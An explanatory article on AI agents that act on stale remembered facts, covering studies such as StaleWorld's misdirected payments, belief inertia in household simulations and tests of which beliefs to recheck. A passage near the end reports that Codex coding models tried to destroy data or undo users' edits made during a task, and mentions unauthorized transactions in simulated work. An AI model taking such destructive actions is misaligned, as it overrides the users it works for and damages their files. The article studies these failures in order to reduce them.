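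## Agents that act on remembered facts

A web search can correct a language model's information about public events. But an agent that runs errands for someone also relies on private facts, such as which contact a phone number belongs to. The model doesn't learn these facts in training, so the software around it stores notes that the agent writes at the end of each task about what it found. When a new request arrives, the software finds the notes most similar to it and adds them to the model's prompt, which lets the agent skip work it has already done.

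Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, show how acting on a remembered fact can go wrong. A user asks an agent to pay a friend back for dinner through the payment app Venmo, and gives the friend's phone number. The agent looks up the number in the user's contacts, finds the matching Venmo address, sends the money and saves the address. The number then passes to a different contact, but the agent receives no notice of the change. The next time the user asks it to pay that number, the agent uses the saved address without repeating the lookup and pays the wrong person.

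The note accurately records what the agent found, and it fits the new request almost perfectly. But it is stale, and the search doesn't detect this because it compares notes with the request, not with the current contacts list. The mistake is also hard to notice afterwards. A mail robot with a stale belief about its door ends up facing a stuck door, but the payment goes through normally, so the agent has no reason to correct its note.

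### Measuring the harm

Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld, a set of 787 tasks in simulated apps for music, payments, messages, email and notes. An agent attempts each task six times and keeps its notes between attempts. In the stable version of a task, the world stays the same. In the changed version, the researchers edit the apps' databases after the third attempt so that the correct answer or the correct target of an action is different, and they give the agent no sign of the change.

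Both versions use the same model, request and limits, so comparing them separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the task. On the 700 main tasks, the success rate of an agent with ordinary notes fell from 0.784 on its first three attempts to 0.184 on its last three in the changed worlds. In the stable worlds it rose from 0.786 to 0.834, because the notes were useful. The change therefore lowered the success rate by 0.648, which is the 0.600 drop plus the 0.048 improvement that a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed. For an agent without memory, the same calculation gives a loss of only 0.028, so the changed tasks were barely harder in themselves.

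When the agent's notes contained an answer from before the change, it gave that old answer in all 1,260 attempts. On tasks that required an action, such as a payment or a text message, it chose the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts after the change, while the agent without notes did so once. The agent with notes still completed more of these attempts (43% versus 37%), so a test that counted only successes would have ranked it higher even though it chose the wrong target far more often.

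The agent failed in the same way when requests were reworded, in a test of 56 tasks that required it to find the right note by meaning. Its task success rate was 0.917 in stable worlds and 0.256 in changed ones, with 73 wrong targets. Accurate search made stale notes more dangerous because the agent nearly always found them.

All these figures apply only when a remembered fact has changed, and most remembered facts will not have. If we count only successes on the 700 tasks, ordinary notes are better than none as long as fewer than about 18% of the remembered facts are stale. The acceptable share would be far lower for payments.

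### Notes that carry their premises

Ren and Zhang's remedy is to save each note with the facts it depends on and a way to look them up. For the payment, those facts are that this phone number belongs to this contact, who has this Venmo address. The software looks up the number again before the agent uses the note, and if the result doesn't match, the agent solves the task from scratch instead. For an answer taken from a document, the software saves a short code computed from the text, and the code changes if anyone edits the document. A successful check confirms whom to pay, but the agent still has to make the payment.

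The table gives results for the last three attempts on the 700 main tasks. The cost index counts one unit for each call to an app, five for each call to the language model, and one for every thousand tokens. The agent in the last row always had correct information about which notes were stale.

| Memory | Success, stable world | Success, changed world | Cost per success, stable | Cost per success, changed |
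|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.724 | 0.689 | 207 | 219 |
| Ordinary notes | 0.834 | 0.184 | 83 | 379 |
| Notes with premise checks | 0.807 | 0.706 | 87 | 163 |
| Perfect knowledge of stale notes | 0.807 | 0.719 | 55 | 127 |

Most of the gap between 0.807 and 0.706 comes from solving changed tasks again, since an agent that knew exactly which notes were stale still had a gap of 0.088. In changed worlds, an agent with checked notes succeeded only slightly more often than one without memory, but at about three quarters of the cost. Checked notes also reduced the number of wrong targets from 143 to one.

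The software rejected all 537 stale notes it checked on the first attempt after the change. This result is less impressive because Ren and Zhang wrote the checks for known kinds of task and had confirmed in advance that each would fail in the changed world. A more informative result is that the software rejected no valid notes in 3,271 checks when they edited unrelated records instead.

A more general version has the language model write its own checking program after it solves a task. On 87 tasks of types that had no hand-written checks, these programs caught 34 of 37 stale notes. The other three were missed because the programs left out a premise. The agent's success rate after the change was 0.559, compared with 0.368 with ordinary notes and 0.552 with no memory.

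The earlier rule for paid checks compared checking a belief with trusting it. Here the alternative is to solve the task again. If a note is still valid with probability p, a check is worth making when

cost of check < p × (cost of solving − cost of using the note)

Suppose solving a task takes 200 units of work, using a note takes 20, and 90% of notes are still valid. Checking each note before using it then saves work on average if the check takes less than 162 units. Most of Ren and Zhang's checks needed only three to eight lookups and no calls to the language model. But if an answer depends on every record, as a total does, checking the premises can take as much work as solving the task. In a separate simulation, checking and solving each took about 11.5 units for such questions, while checking took about 6 for simpler ones.

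Checks that use fewer lookups can miss changes. To check which song a user has played most, the software confirms that the list of songs is the same and that the top three still have their old play counts. This check would miss a jump by the tenth song to first place. When Ren and Zhang made changes of this kind in 18 tasks, the checks with fewer lookups missed all of them. Checking every song caught all 18 but took an average of 28 lookups instead of 9.

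An agent could also discard its notes after a fixed number of attempts. In runs of ten attempts with changes at irregular times, agents that discarded their notes after two, three or four attempts succeeded on 66% to 70% of attempts after a change. An agent that checked its notes and told the model which premise had failed succeeded on 89%.

### Changes that a later remark implies

An agent may have no database in which to check a fact about the user's own life. The only evidence that the fact has changed may be a remark about something else. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. An assistant that then plans the user's commute should not suggest the bike, even though the second message never mentions cycling.

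Their test has 400 such cases, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg. For each case, the researchers asked directly whether the old fact was still true, asked a second question that assumed it was, and made an ordinary request that depended on the new situation. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. The last three rows all use the same model, GPT-4o mini.

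| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22 | 63 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59 | 4 | 31 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 2 | 23 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, no added memory | 20 | 0 | 6 | 8.7 |
| With LightMem | 37 | 1 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| With CUPMem | 90 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the plain models, usually recognized that a fact was out of date when asked. But it usually went along with a request that assumed the fact was still true, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rode every day. It also did worse when one fact undermined another (46%) than when two remarks concerned the same fact (64%).

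The records of LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems, show that finding the new evidence isn't enough to produce a correct answer. For questions that assumed the old fact was still true, LightMem retrieved the new remark 77.5% of the time, but its answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. When a new remark arrived, it found the old note that the remark undermined in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

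Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to revise notes as soon as new information arrives. It looks for old notes that the information might affect, including notes on other subjects, and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, or mark it as stale or unknown. This made the agent much better at rejecting false assumptions, though it still failed most ordinary requests. CUPMem revises notes only in response to a remark, so it could not have detected that the phone number had been reassigned.

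Some of the answers that the test counts as correct are debatable. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during constant dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there. But the user might be on holiday, so a sensible assistant would become less sure of the old note and ask whether the user has moved.

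### Evidence that an agent sees and ignores

Agents can also hold on to a belief after seeing evidence against it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In their opening example, an agent sees a knife on a countertop, then reasons that it still has to find a knife and keeps searching.

Researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored what it had just observed when reasoning. To measure the agent's beliefs, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key was in the box, and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no". To correct for the model's general leaning towards one answer, they subtracted the difference in scores it gave without any history. The agent had no strong belief before it acted, but it had a strong, wrong belief after acting and before seeing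 the result. Seeing the result weakened this belief only slightly. The researchers call this belief inertia.

When researchers added a correct description of the world to the agents' histories, the agents' beliefs became correct and they succeeded much more often. This suggests that the agents could reason well enough from correct beliefs, although the description may also have given them other useful information. The researchers picked cases in which an agent had ignored an observation, so the measurements describe how such failures happen, not how common they are.

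Under their remedy, the agent writes down what it expected its last action to do, compares this with what happened, and updates a written summary of the situation. The prompt shows the agent the new observation before it writes its expectation, so this is not a true prediction. The method still raised success rates, by an average of about 10 percentage points for trained agents and 3 for agents that only received new instructions. In unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, which involve simple science experiments, the success rate of a small model trained by reinforcement learning rose from 52.8% to 70.8%. More reasoning does not explain the gains. In a test on ALFWorld, an agent told to reflect several times used more reasoning tokens than the new method but succeeded on 46.3% of tasks, compared with 49.8% for the new method.

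In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to an agent's rules about how its world works. The agent writes each rule as a testable claim that a certain action has a certain result under certain conditions. A rule can influence the agent's plans only after several independent observations have supported it. Counterexamples narrow the rule and can eventually retire it. In one test, a blue key opened a door for 20 episodes, then a green key opened it for the next 20, without notice. In the easiest version, the agent succeeded in 83% of episodes before the switch and 78% after it, compared with 48% and 50% for the same agent without learned rules.

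The agent discovered the change the first time it relied on the old rule, because the blue key no longer worked. Its actions also had predictable results. The researchers acknowledge that random results would require statistical tests instead of fixed numbers of examples.

### Choosing what to check

When a stale belief produces no visible failure, the agent has to decide which beliefs to check. Song and Cai (2026) tested this in *Ask the World Before Acting*, using GPT-4o mini in three small simulated worlds. One had tools that depended on one another, and the other two had objects and routes that could change by themselves. Checking a belief revealed the truth but used one of the agent's limited steps.

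The EnvProbe method gives each belief a priority by adding four numbers: its importance to the task, how closely the next action depends on it, the time since the agent last checked it, and the model's stated uncertainty about it. The agent checks the highest-priority belief if its priority passes a threshold and the agent has checks left.

In the tool world, 43% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31% for an agent that checked at regular intervals. In the other two worlds, the figures were 34% and 30%. But in another comparison in those worlds, an agent that never checked anything finished with 39% correct. The runs may not be directly comparable, since one of the other methods scored differently across comparisons, but they give little reason to think that checking helped there.

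The model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to which beliefs to check, just as a world model's ensemble disagreement was a poor guide to quiet changes. An agent that checks only the beliefs it is unsure about will never check one that it holds confidently but wrongly. In the tool world, leaving uncertainty out of the priority raised the share of correct beliefs from 43% to 49%, while leaving out importance to the task lowered it to 27%.

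More accurate beliefs about the world did not always help the agent complete its task. When Song and Cai left out uncertainty, the agent had more correct beliefs, but its success rate fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to the steps the agent used for checking.

### Files, permissions and instructions that change during a task

In StaleWorld, changes happen only between attempts. On a long task, the world can also change while the agent is working. A coding agent may read a file, spend an hour on related changes, and then write a new version based on what it read. If the user has edited the file in the meantime, the agent may overwrite the edit. It may also notice the unexpected edit and undo it.

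OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's Codex models were more likely to try to destroy data when they came across edits that a user had made during a task. One plausible reason is that the edited files no longer match what the agent remembers, and restoring an old version makes them match again.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. It also added instructions for the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. A new test measures whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. A copy of the results on OwnYourAI lists scores of 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI used the test again for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

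An agent can preserve a user's edits and still rely on outdated information about the files. If the user renames a function, the agent might keep the new name in that file but use the old name elsewhere. To avoid this, the agent has to reread the file and revise its plan. The software can prompt it to do so by comparing the file with the version the agent last read, just as a premise check compares a document with its saved code.

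Even then, the file could change between the check and the write. Many databases and storage systems guard against this with a conditional write, which succeeds only if the record still matches the version the agent read. A payment service could similarly refuse a transfer if the phone number no longer belonged to the expected person.

Permissions are easier to keep track of than instructions because computer systems usually enforce them. If an administrator withdraws an agent's access, the agent's next attempt to use it fails with an error message. But a manager might approve a purchase on Monday and decide against it on Tuesday without recording the decision. The agent's note would still be an accurate record of Monday's approval, and no lookup would reveal the change. For a large purchase, the agent should ask again if the approval is more than a few days old.

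### What greater capability changes

More capable models are better at noticing changes that the evidence implies. In the test by Chao and colleagues, the larger Qwen3.5 model scored 31.3% and the smaller one 14.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% and a lighter Gemini model 22.4%. But the test concerned changes that left some trace in the conversation. Without such a trace, an agent would have to look up a phone number to learn that it had passed to someone else, however well the agent could reason.

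A more capable agent's success rate can also fall further when its notes go stale. On 100 StaleWorld tasks, Ren and Zhang's main model with ordinary notes had a success rate of 0.873 in stable worlds and 0.283 in changed ones. A weaker model scored 0.497 and 0.090. The stronger model's rate fell further because it had made better use of its notes when they were valid. Two models, both from the Qwen family, are weak evidence of a general trend.

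The argument that greater capability raises the stakes relies mostly on reasoning about how people will use more capable agents. Part of the argument is that an agent that takes more actions between checks will take more of them based on outdated facts. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoices and checks the supplier's bank details once a day. If the details change at a random moment, on average half of that day's payments go to the old account, which is five payments for an agent that makes ten a day and 500 for one that makes 1,000. None of the experiments varied the number of actions per check.

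People may also leave a more capable agent to work alone for longer, which gives the world more time to change between the agent's observations. StaleWorld offers a small measurement of this effect, using fixed expiry times for agents' notes. Agents that kept their notes for two or three attempts succeeded about 70% of the time after a change, compared with 66% for those that kept them for four. But an agent that works faster leaves less time for the world to change. A file with a 1% chance of changing each hour has about a 3% chance of changing during a three-hour task, but only about a 0.2% chance if the agent finishes in ten minutes.

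The third concern is that people will trust capable agents with actions that are harder to reverse. In StaleWorld, the researchers counted the wrong payments but could not measure lasting damage, because they restored the apps after every attempt. Newer models may be more careful in general. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in simulated work, such as unauthorized transactions, but that result does not isolate mistakes caused by stale information. Software can also hold an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user approves them, but it can't hold back a payment or message that has already gone out, so the agent should check the recipient immediately before sending it.
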